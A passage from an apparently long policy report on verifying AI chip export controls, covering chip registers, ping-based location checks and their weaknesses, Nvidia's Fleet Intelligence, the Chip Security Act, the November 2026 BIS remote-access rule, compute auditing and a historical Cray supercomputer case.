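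The quality of each check probably matters even more than the formula implies, because the formula assumes that checks are independent, while one smuggling ring is likely to use the same kind of substitute throughout. If inspectors only read labels and all the labels are convincing, *q* is close to zero for every server, and they could check all 10,000 chips and find nothing. Mixing methods helps, for example by reading the serial numbers on most machines, then powering up and closely examining a few of them.

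An auditor may also find chips missing when the operator is honest. The hypothetical operator replaces about 45 faulty chips a year. If its list is a year old and still includes them, an auditor who makes 299 checks has about a 74 percent chance of picking at least one of them.

### What would a chip register contain?

To establish that a chip is missing, an auditor has to compare the chips in the building with a record of what should be there. Usually no such record exists outside the operator's own files. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS has the quantities and end users named in licence applications and export filings. Those figures give the total ever shipped to a buyer rather than its current stock. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, although the programme for approved data centres does.

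Several proposals would therefore create a central chip register. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would make data-centre operators register the chips they own and where those chips are. CNAS would also have owners report when they resell, lose or destroy one. Taken together, the proposals call for an entry for each chip with:

- a unique identifier that is hard to alter
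- the legal owner, and the company that physically holds the chip if that is someone else
- the address where it is installed
- each transfer since manufacture
- any report of damage, loss or destruction

An auditor could use such a register to see which chips to request and which missing chips have already been explained. CNAS proposes collecting the data by attaching a reporting requirement to licences that BIS would normally approve. Purchases of eight or fewer chips, about one server's worth, would be exempt as long as they remained a small part of the market.

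An operator could still leave chips off the register, and a sample drawn from the register would never include them. The auditor therefore also has to choose machines on the floor and look them up in the register. Another test is to compare the number of chips an operator has imported with the number its data centres can hold. According to Tom's Hardware, American officials became interested in Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Southeast Asia, partly because it had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold. The comparison did not prove diversion, but it gave officials a reason to ask where the other chips were. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive told senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that the company was still investigating.

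The best place to start a register of chips is the factory. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make suitable chips in 2023. If officials recorded output there and every later transfer, the last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that this would encourage every company in the chain to watch for diversion. It also proposes random audits of the register, at suppliers as well as data centres. The millions of chips already sold are harder to register. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* found no sign that anyone had tracked them centrally, so their entries would initially depend on owners' declarations and makers' sales records.

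### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long used similar methods. Its inspectors count material, attach seals that reveal tampering and install cameras in protective cases. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that the agency verified 25,000 seals in 2019 and 2020, and estimates that its inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year.

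The same paper calculates the inspections needed in a future world with 2.5 billion AI chips. If a serious violation required 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detecting it, or 580,000 if it required only 10,000. The lower figure is less than half the IAEA's estimated count, and the higher is about four times that count, which would be a large but not absurd task.

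Seals would probably work less well on AI servers than on nuclear containers, which can stay shut for long periods. Technicians at the hypothetical data centre replace a faulty chip almost every week, and each time they would have to break a seal and account for it.

The main warning comes from Iraq, where the IAEA failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Avellar and Grunewald attribute this partly to the agency's early focus on routine inspections of particular facilities. Inspectors could check the declared sites correctly and still know nothing about undeclared ones. The agency later began to assess each country as a whole, using a much wider range of information. United Nations inspectors also installed remote-controlled cameras at Iraqi test stands for missile engines, but cameras can only cover sites that inspectors already know about.

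A chip buyer could exploit the same weakness by keeping 10,000 licensed chips, all accounted for, in one building and running smuggled chips in another. Every sample from the first building would pass, however large the sample and however carefully the auditor examined each chip. Finding the second building would take other evidence, such as trade records, electricity data, intelligence or a whistleblower.

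*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that verification probably cannot rely mainly on searching for secret data centres. From a distance, AI chips are hard to tell apart from other computers, and an operator can hide them among ordinary servers. A search might find a site with more than 50,000 chips, but the paper describes tracking chips from the factory as more reliable, because inspectors would then know whether any were missing before they started searching.

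## Can a chip prove its own location?

Visiting a site or having a chip mailed in shows where the chip was on one day. Software could check every connected chip far more often by sending it a message and timing the reply. Specialists call this delay-based or ping-based location verification. It gives only a rough position, but that can be enough to show that a chip is not in China. CNAS (2025) recommended that chip designers add software to let owners prove this.

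Satellite positioning, as used in phones, would be much more precise than timing. But it is easier to falsify, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that favours timing. The CSET team also considered working out a chip's location from the networks it connects to. Tavenner reports that only timing and physical inspection, of all the methods the team assessed, met its four criteria.

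### Timing the reply

Advanced AI chips contain a secret key, a long number unique to each chip. A chip can use its key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the secret. This is called attestation. A location check uses it in three steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
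3. The server checks the signature and uses its own clock to measure how long the exchange took.

The signature shows which chip replied. The random number stops a cheat from recording an old reply and playing it back. The time limits how far away the chip can be, because signals travel at a limited speed:

**maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms). The signal has to travel there and back, so if a server in Singapore gets a correct reply from a chip after 5 ms, the chip is at most 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 ms. The 5 ms reply therefore rules out mainland China, but the chip could still be in Malaysia.

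| Time for reply to reach Singapore | Maximum distance | Could it be in Kuala Lumpur? | In Shenzhen? | In Beijing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | No | No | No |
| 5 ms | 500 km | Yes | No | No |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Yes | Yes | No |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A slow reply is weak evidence of a chip's location, because a 50 ms reply could come from Beijing or from the building next door over a congested network. The measured delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark. An honest operator therefore needs a good connection and a nearby landmark to prove where the chip is.

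Several landmarks can narrow the area. Suppose a second server, in Kuala Lumpur, gets a reply from the same chip in 2 ms. The chip must be within 200 km of that city. Singapore is about 300 km away, so a chip licensed for Singapore has moved.

It is harder to verify which country a chip is in when it is near a border, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests combining several network-based methods for such chips. Hanoi is about 130 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.3 ms to rule China out. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) points out that smugglers could choose sites where the location estimates are ambiguous. It also cites CSET's estimate that a worldwide system would need 39 to 500 landmarks.

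Timing would also do little to police the H200 chips that Chinese companies can now buy under licence. A landmark in Shanghai could confirm that a chip was in or near the city, but not whether it was in the licensed data centre or a military laboratory 20 km away.

### How could someone cheat?

A cheat can easily delay a reply, for example by sending it on a detour. Under the formula above, this can only make it seem that the chip might be further away. But some methods estimate a position from typical delays to several landmarks, and a cheat can shift that estimate by delaying some replies more than others.

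Making a distant chip look close is harder. Internet traffic usually takes indirect routes, so a verifier might assume an average speed of 100 km per ms to get a tighter estimate. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen, with a fast, direct line to Singapore, could then reply in about 26 ms and appear to be within 1,300 km of Singapore. Avellar and Grunewald list such private fibre among the ways to evade the check. Assuming the full 200 km per ms removes most of this risk but gives a looser estimate. Some radio and laser links approach 300 km per ms, the speed of light in a vacuum. Even at that speed, a 5 ms reply puts the chip within 750 km of Singapore, still far from China.

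An attacker could also target the equipment. Someone who took over a landmark could record false times. Someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, as *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns, and install it on an ordinary computer in Singapore. That computer could then answer location checks for a chip running in Shenzhen, and its response times would be consistent with Singapore. The paper proposes identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key.

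Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes rewarding makers of more secure chips with looser export limits. Burga expects deception about chips' locations to be very difficult on a large scale, but would not rely on built-in security features to export chips to China or Russia, because a sufficiently motivated government might defeat them.

### The prototype and the cost

Engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chip, according to Avellar and Grunewald, who do not give its accuracy. Burga puts the method's general accuracy at tens to hundreds of miles. The prototype shows that the idea works on a real chip, but it is weak evidence of how well a worldwide system would work despite poor connections or deliberate cheating.

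Avellar and Grunewald still rate the method as highly effective, the same rating they give site visits. CSET's more cautious *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) also recommends timing, but warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. The cautious view fits the evidence better until someone publishes results from a trial in which skilled attackers try to fool the system.

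The cost of location verification is modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware, the basic software built into a chip, and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. For a million chips, the landmarks would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026).

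Designers have to choose which part of the system signs the reply. According to R Street Institute's summary of CSET's comparison, ordinary software is the cheapest option but the least secure. New hardware is the most secure, but it cannot help with chips customers already own. CSET recommends a firmware update as a compromise, although some controlled chips lack the protected area the update would use.

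### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free, optional tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. The tool combines measurements of communication delays with telemetry, the data that servers report about their own operation, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The tool's records feed into BIS audits.

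On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) based outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects the wider compliance programme to especially affect Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore. The announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to the Senate about export controls.

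Stanciuc reports that Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Customers worldwide own millions of AI chips, and if the total were 5 million, 100,000 would be 2 percent of it. It is also less than a quarter of the estimated 450,000 chips that smugglers took into China in 2024 and 2025. The number of chips worldwide also keeps growing. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that their combined computing capacity has risen about 3.3 times a year since 2022, though partly because each new chip is faster.

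The customers who volunteered for the tool were the least likely to be smuggling. The new requirement will help because it reaches companies that did not volunteer. But it covers only neoclouds, so a front company could avoid it by saying that it wanted the chips for its own software business. The requirement also does not reach chips that smugglers have already taken to China, whose owners have no reason to install the software.

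Fleet Intelligence gives BIS better evidence than the buyer's word, because a buyer cannot easily fake a fast reply from a distant chip. But the evidence is not independent of the seller, which designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers that measure the delays. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, to avoid a conflict of interest.

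An outside operator would still depend on Nvidia for the firmware and for the list that matches keys to chips. BIS could test the results by sending inspectors to a random sample of the sites that Fleet Intelligence reports as normal. If chips were missing from those sites, BIS would know that someone was defeating the tool or that Nvidia was not passing on its findings.

### What the method misses

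Location checks work only once a chip has power and a network connection. A chip in a shipping container cannot reply, so the method would not detect smugglers diverting it in transit. BIS could later notice that the chip had never sent its first reply, but only if BIS had a register showing when and where the owner was supposed to install it.

An owner can also switch a chip off or disconnect it. Burga argues that this would alert BIS, because the chip would stop proving that it was in the right place. This works well if few chips stop responding for innocent reasons. At the fault rate in the American supercomputing centre described earlier, about 4,500 out of every million chips would fail and stop responding each year. Network outages would add more, and some owners keep sensitive systems off the internet. BIS would have to decide which cases to investigate, and a smuggler who diverted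 a few chips at a time could report them as broken.

A correct location also does not show who is using the chip. If the tenant in the hypothetical data centre sublet its chips to a Chinese developer, every chip would still reply promptly from the licensed address.

### Security, privacy and hidden access

R Street Institute's main objection is that location checks could make chips less secure. The key is stored in a protected area, separate from the rest of the system, that also guards customers' data. The institute argues that opening a network path to this area would give attackers a way in and defeat the purpose of isolating it. Attackers could also flood the landmarks with traffic until they stopped working, and thousands of chips would appear to stop responding at once.

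Avellar and Grunewald propose that the connection carry only challenges and replies, which would give attackers much less to exploit than a general network path would. The chip's protected area already signs statements that help remote customers check the chip, so location checks would extend an existing function. Still, the objection is a good reason for outside experts to test the firmware before it goes onto millions of chips, since one flaw could affect them all.

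Burga replies to privacy concerns that a timing check reveals only the broad area where a chip is and transmits no private data. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for a law requiring location checks, adds that companies would keep the results and alert the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Both replies are reasonable for a simple timing check but less convincing for Fleet Intelligence, which also collects telemetry from customers' servers and supplies records for government audits.

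Chinese officials worry that a chip able to report its location could do other things on American orders. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in its H20 chip, citing calls in Congress for tracking. Nvidia responded, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A location check does not let anyone decrypt a customer's data.

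It does not let anyone switch off the chip either, although a later firmware update could add that ability. A Chinese buyer therefore has to trust Nvidia about future updates as well as the current one. Nvidia could ease the concern by letting outsiders inspect its firmware, but a government that suspects American pressure on the company may still prefer Chinese chips.

### The Chip Security Act

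Congress may soon require some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed its own version in March 2026. On 8 December 2026 negotiators released the text of the annual defence bill, which included the act. The bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new export controls within days.

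The committee's March version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether anyone has diverted the chip, as far as practicable and with techniques feasible at the time. It need not be part of the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that any one of about four options is enough, including timing and periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman also objects that periodic audits need not be random, so a buyer might know when to expect them.

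Shao (2026), in a legal analysis, criticises the bill for ambiguous wording and a lack of enforcement mechanisms. The ambiguity leaves the Commerce Department free to order frequent timing checks through independent landmarks or to accept companies' own statements about where their chips are, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes as another option in the bill. Such statements would add little to the paperwork that exporters already collect.

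In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The company is about to require foreign cloud providers to use a similar tool, which makes it hard for it to call the idea infeasible.

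CSET suggests a middle course in which companies could at first choose their own method, to develop and test different systems. After a trial period, BIS would either require the best of them or keep the choice open. CSET would also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. If the defence bill becomes law in December 2026 with the March deadline unchanged, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

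## Can anyone tell who is using exported chips, and for what?

A chip can pass every location check and still be used by a company that could not legally have bought it. For example, while the chips stay in a licensed data centre in Malaysia, a Chinese AI developer could rent them directly, through a subsidiary in Singapore, or from a reseller that has rented them in bulk.

Until November 2026, American law treated buying chips differently from renting them remotely. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence to receive advanced chips wherever it operates. But the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network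 was not subject to the EAR, a view it reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary that needed a licence to receive a single server could therefore rent 10,000 chips in a nearby data centre without one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security can restrict cloud access as a condition of a chip licence, and its January 2026 rule for China does something similar by making exporters list certain remote users. Avellar and Grunewald note that Americans may also need a licence to help train a model for a company from an embargoed country if they know the model will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

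### The November 2026 rule

BIS closed much of this gap with an interim final rule, a kind of rule that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. BIS (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it in an announcement dated 15 November. The text went on public display the next day, and the rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it.

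Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing to a company from an embargoed country or Macau. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule covers indirect as well as direct access, so it would apply to the sublet in the hypothetical data centre. BIS decides applications case by case.

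The rule covers overseas data centres "wherever located", and whether it applies depends on where the customer has its headquarters. A data centre in Norway therefore needs a licence if it rents enough chips to a developer headquartered in Shanghai. Press accounts differ on where the data centre has to be. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described restrictions on data centres in countries under an American arms embargo.

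The threshold of 12 million units, or 800 chips in the earlier example, applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sharing resources, balancing work and copying data as a single system. An operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's computing between two linked data centres.

An operator may need a licence long after its chips arrive. For example, an operator that buys chips for a local bank in 2027 must get a licence before renting 2,000 of them to a Chinese developer in 2028. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule gives the 90 days to data centres that want to continue an existing service, although Johnson described them as a deadline for companies with pending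 or ongoing chip sales. Shipments already on their way have a separate, conditional 30-day grace period.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. Whether a data centre needs a licence therefore depends on what the customer does with the chips as well as who the customer is. A data centre could rent 5,000 chips to a Chinese online retailer for recommending products without a licence, but would need one if the retailer moved 1,000 of them to training a language model.

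Exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers and look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in embargoed countries. If a Chinese developer lies convincingly to a cloud provider that asks sensible questions, the provider would probably lack the "knowledge" that triggers the licence requirement, and the developer would still get its computing power.

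A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent do not need this licence if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. They still appear to need one for remote access, so an American cloud company in Malaysia could not freely rent 1,000 chips to a Chinese developer. BIS also warned that it might respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls if governments tolerate evasion.

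### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

Under the November rule, BIS regulates renting only indirectly, through its authority over the chips. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Oregon appears to fall outside the rule, because those chips never left the United States. The legal status of data centres' arrangements with Chinese companies from before the rule is also in some doubt. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about it "significant but contestable".

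The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote access to advanced computing when that access poses a risk to national security or foreign policy. Representative Mike Lawler sponsors the House version and Senator Dave McCormick the Senate version. Congress was still considering the bill in July 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald. It was not among the three chip-export acts that AIAIAI.FYI listed in the December defence bill.

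### Who owns the customer?

Exporters mostly check customers by collecting documents, such as their registration, address and financial statements. Avellar and Grunewald propose a more thorough check for high-risk sales. The exporter would identify the customer's directors, data-centre addresses, parents, subsidiaries and ultimate owners, including the size of each ownership stake. It would then screen the customer against the Entity List and four other government lists. Commercial software can do much of this, but it can miss a hidden owner if its records are incomplete or out of date.

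The exporter also has to know how large an ownership stake triggers restrictions. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties together own at least 50 percent, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List*. A company owned 30 percent by one listed firm and 20 percent by another would fall under the rule, but a company whose only listed owner held 49 percent would not. BIS then suspended the rule for a year, until 9 November 2026, in exchange for China's suspension of new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

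An exporter that repeated its ownership check every quarter might notice when the fund bought the hypothetical operator's parent company. The same check would not reveal that the tenant was subletting to a Chinese developer, because the tenant and developer are connected only by a private contract, which company registers do not record.

Avellar and Grunewald also want independent auditors to confirm that exporters do these checks properly. BIS would have to set up a system for accrediting the auditors, since none exists yet. Exporters would upload a report on each large customer, and software would compare the reports with export licences and shipping records. BIS would then know whom to ask if, for example, 2,000 chips had gone to a customer with no report.

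Reported chip sales can be checked against the shipping records held by carriers and customs offices. Renting out chips creates no such records, so if a dishonest cloud provider left a customer out of its reports, BIS would have no customs filing to show that the customer existed. An auditor could add up the chips assigned to all reported customers and compare the total with the number running in the building. If 10,000 chips were busy and the reported customers accounted for 7,000, the provider would have to explain the other 3,000.

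### Does the declared use make sense?

An auditor can also compare a customer's stated plans with its known line of business. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biological research laboratory that uses an unusually large amount of computing. The auditor would look at the customer's registration, annual reports and accounts, preferably with help from someone who knows the local records.

They rate this check as low in effectiveness, because a front company can choose a line of business that needs many chips. The tenant in the hypothetical data centre did so when it declared "commercial language software". But the auditor can also ask whether the customer could afford the chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, 8,000 chips cost about $140 million a year. A software firm with annual sales of $10 million could not pay that from its own business, so someone else must be providing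 the money, and the operator can ask who. It might be a legitimate investor or an undisclosed customer.

A more basic weakness of checks based on size is that they may miss some of the most dangerous uses. Avellar and Grunewald point out that such uses, including developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need an exceptional amount of computing. A laboratory that rents 50 chips for such work would look like any of thousands of ordinary customers.

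### Counting the computing

A cloud provider can estimate how much computing a customer has used from its own records. Avellar and Grunewald take the method from *Governing Through the Cloud*, an earlier paper by Heim and colleagues. It measures work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers:

**FLOP = peak rate × utilisation × seconds × number of chips**

The peak rate is the maximum number of operations a chip can do per second. Utilisation is the share of that rate the chip achieves on average, which is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

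Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 90 days. Each can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40 percent utilisation.

1. Ninety days is 90 × 86,400 = 7,776,000 seconds.
2. Each chip does 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.
3. Over 90 days, one chip does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations.
4. The 1,000 chips together do about **3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP**.

The job takes 2.16 million chip-hours, which is enough to train a serious model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024.

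Utilisation is the least certain number. A provider that cannot measure it can assume a typical value or estimate it from power consumption. If the true figure could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent, the total could be from 1.6 to 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The peak rate is also uncertain, because many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A provider that assumed 16-bit work when the customer used 8-bit numbers could undercount by half. Chip-hours are more reliable, since the provider charges for them and the customer would dispute an inflated bill.

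Avellar and Grunewald would have providers report each large customer's total twice a year. A 90-day job that began in January would finish in early April, about three months before the end of the first reporting period. The report could help BIS punish a violation or refuse the provider's next order, but it would come too late to stop the training.

The November rule limits capacity, the combined speed of the chips a customer can use at one time, rather than this total. A Chinese developer with 700 chips could stay below the threshold for a year and do 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times as much as in the example. Another developer that rented 1,000 chips for a day would cross the threshold despite doing only about 1 percent of the example's work. Limiting capacity probably helps BIS, because an operator can check capacity before signing a contract, without predicting how hard the customer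 will use the chips.

### Splitting the job among three providers

The customer could also divide the 1,000 chips among three unrelated cloud providers. Chips of this speed score about 16,000 units each with 16-bit numbers, so all 1,000 together score about 16 million, above the threshold.

| | Chips | Total processing performance | Chip-hours in 90 days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 400 | 6.4 million | 864,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
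| Provider B | 300 | 4.8 million | 648,000 | 0.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Provider C | 300 | 4.8 million | 648,000 | 0.9 × 10²⁴ |
| All three together | 1,000 | 16 million | 2,160,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |

Each provider has accurate records of a mid-sized customer well below the threshold, but none of them sees the last row. The rule adds linked data centres together, but these three providers do not share resources or balance work with each other. Only the customer's own software connects them, and it is unclear whether BIS would treat that as a link.

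Splitting a training job across cities slows it down, because chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly, and connections between cities are much slower than those inside a building. If chip utilisation fell from 40 to 20 percent, a 90-day job would take 180 days and the total rent would double. A customer with no legal alternative might accept that. Work that divides easily, such as running many copies of a finished model, would slow down much less.

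If the customer instead used all 1,000 chips at provider A for 30 days, then moved to B and C in turn, each provider would again supply a third of the computing, but each would now exceed 12 million units and need a licence if it knew who the customer was. The rule may therefore miss a job split among providers at the same time, even though it covers the same job when the customer uses them one after another.

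Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. If three providers each reported a customer called Red River Software, a central office could add up the customer's chips in minutes. But a careful customer would open the accounts through three companies with different names and directors. The office would then have to discover that the companies had a common owner, or notice that the same bank account paid all three bills.

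The reporting threshold also has to be well below the licensing threshold. If providers reported only customers with more than 500 chips, the office would not hear about any of these three accounts, whereas a threshold of 200 chips would require providers to report all three.

### Can a provider recognise training?

A provider can learn more than its bills show by measuring power use, network traffic and chip activity, without reading the customer's data. All three typically differ between large training runs and services that answer users' requests.

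| Measurement | Large training run | Answering users' requests |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Many servers rise and fall together as they calculate and exchange results | Demand changes with the number of users, often by time of day |
| Network traffic | Heavy, regular traffic among the servers | Many small exchanges with the outside world |
| Chip activity | The same large group stays busy for days or weeks | The number of busy chips changes from hour to hour |

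Some work is hard to classify as either training a model or using one. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model generates many answers, and the training software then adjusts the model's weights according to how good those answers were. The chips spend much of their time generating text, just as they would for users. A company that uses a finished model to process millions of stored documents can keep its chips busy around the clock, which may look like training.

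A customer that knows what the provider measures can also disguise its work. It could run useless calculations to smooth out changes in power use, or slow the exchange of data between servers. Both would waste computing time, making evasion more expensive but still possible.

Even an accurate classifier would raise many false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers, 20 of whom are secretly training large models, and its software correctly classifies 95 percent of those 20 and 95 percent of the rest. The software would flag 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980. Only 28 percent of the flagged customers would be training large models, so the provider would need other evidence before it cut anyone off.

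Separating training from other work would be of limited use in enforcing the November rule. BIS wrote the rule to cover computing that can train or run advanced models, so a Chinese developer above the threshold cannot avoid a licence by showing that it only answers users' requests. It is harder to distinguish a recommender system from a language model, because companies also train recommender systems on large groups of chips, and their power use may rise and fall in a similar pattern. To check the exemption, an auditor might have to ask the customer for details of the model.

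None of these measurements shows the purpose of the work any better than the number of chip-hours does.

### Confidentiality and cost

Checks that reveal more about how chips are used usually also expose more about the customer. A provider already knows the customer's name, payment details and number of chips, so it could easily report them. But the report would go to a foreign government, and a rival could use those facts to work out how quickly the customer is growing. Detailed power and traffic records are more sensitive because they could reveal when a company started training a new model and roughly how large the job was.

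Reading a customer's code and data would reveal the most about how exported chips are used. It would also expose trade secrets and perhaps medical or financial records, and many customers would move to another provider. Some newer chips let customers encrypt their work so that even the operator cannot read it. If the United States demanded weaker encryption, American chips would become less attractive abroad, and inspectors who read the work still could not tell how someone might later use a model trained on the chips.

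Avellar and Grunewald would limit the burden by auditing only large customers in high-risk places. They rate audits of the computing a provider supplies as moderately effective and relatively invasive. That effectiveness rating seems fair for catching a single large customer at an honest provider, but it is generous for a dishonest provider, because the provider itself supplies the logs, bills and usage figures.

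Providers could sensibly start by checking the owners, chip counts and payments of every large customer, since these reveal a good deal without exposing the customer's work. They could then examine power and traffic if those records are inconsistent. A central office could collect the reports under a duty of secrecy, so competing providers would not have to show each other their customer lists. Providers would still have to pay to trace owners, which is likely to cost much more for a private company with parent companies in several countries than for a listed one.

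### G42's assurance framework

G42, the Abu Dhabi company that can receive advanced chips without a licence until April 2027, has announced its own scheme, the Assurance Compute Framework. It is meant for countries in Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Avellar and Grunewald say the framework is still under development and aims to make the end use of computing more transparent. They suggest that their line-of-business checks and computing audits could support it.

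The framework could help BIS, which no longer reviews G42's individual chip orders. If G42 regularly reported its large customers, who owns them and how much capacity each customer used, BIS would learn more about how the chips are used than it normally does from a chip licence.

But G42 would be reporting on its own customers while hoping to keep its access to American chips. An outside assessor would need the original records and the freedom to choose which customers to examine. The assessor could trace those customers' owners, compare their bills with chip activity, and calculate how much capacity Chinese companies were using. If that figure differed much from G42's, BIS would have reason to doubt the rest of G42's reports.

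## How well have official checks after export worked?

American officials were checking on exported computers long before AI chips existed. In the 1980s they negotiated safeguards for individual supercomputers, and in the late 1990s Congress ordered them to visit every powerful computer sold to any of 50 countries. When the host government allowed a visit, officials could usually find the machine, but they rarely established what it was being used for.

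### A weather computer for India

In the mid-1980s India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. US officials feared that India would use it for defence work, or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. The two governments spent a year deadlocked over safeguards. The United States wanted Americans to operate the machine and inspectors to arrive without warning, and India objected that both demands infringed its sovereignty. By December 1986 the United States had reportedly dropped both demands, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*.

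President Reagan made the sale of a Cray computer to India depend on a safeguards agreement, according to a letter to India's prime minister held in the National Security Archive. The governments signed in October 1987, after India settled for a one-processor Cray instead of a two-processor one, the Los Angeles Times reported in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. Martin and Raghuram write in *Fray over Cray* that the United States kept the machine under its direct security until 1994.

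The safeguards seem to have stopped at least one attempt at misuse. In 1992 the *Times of India* reported that scientists had tried to use the weather computer for urgent work on a combat aircraft and missiles, and that staff had turned them away. Cray cited the story as proof that its safeguards worked (Auerbach 1993, *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*). Cray had an interest in saying so, but the story is more believable because the Indian press published it as a complaint about American "highhandedness".

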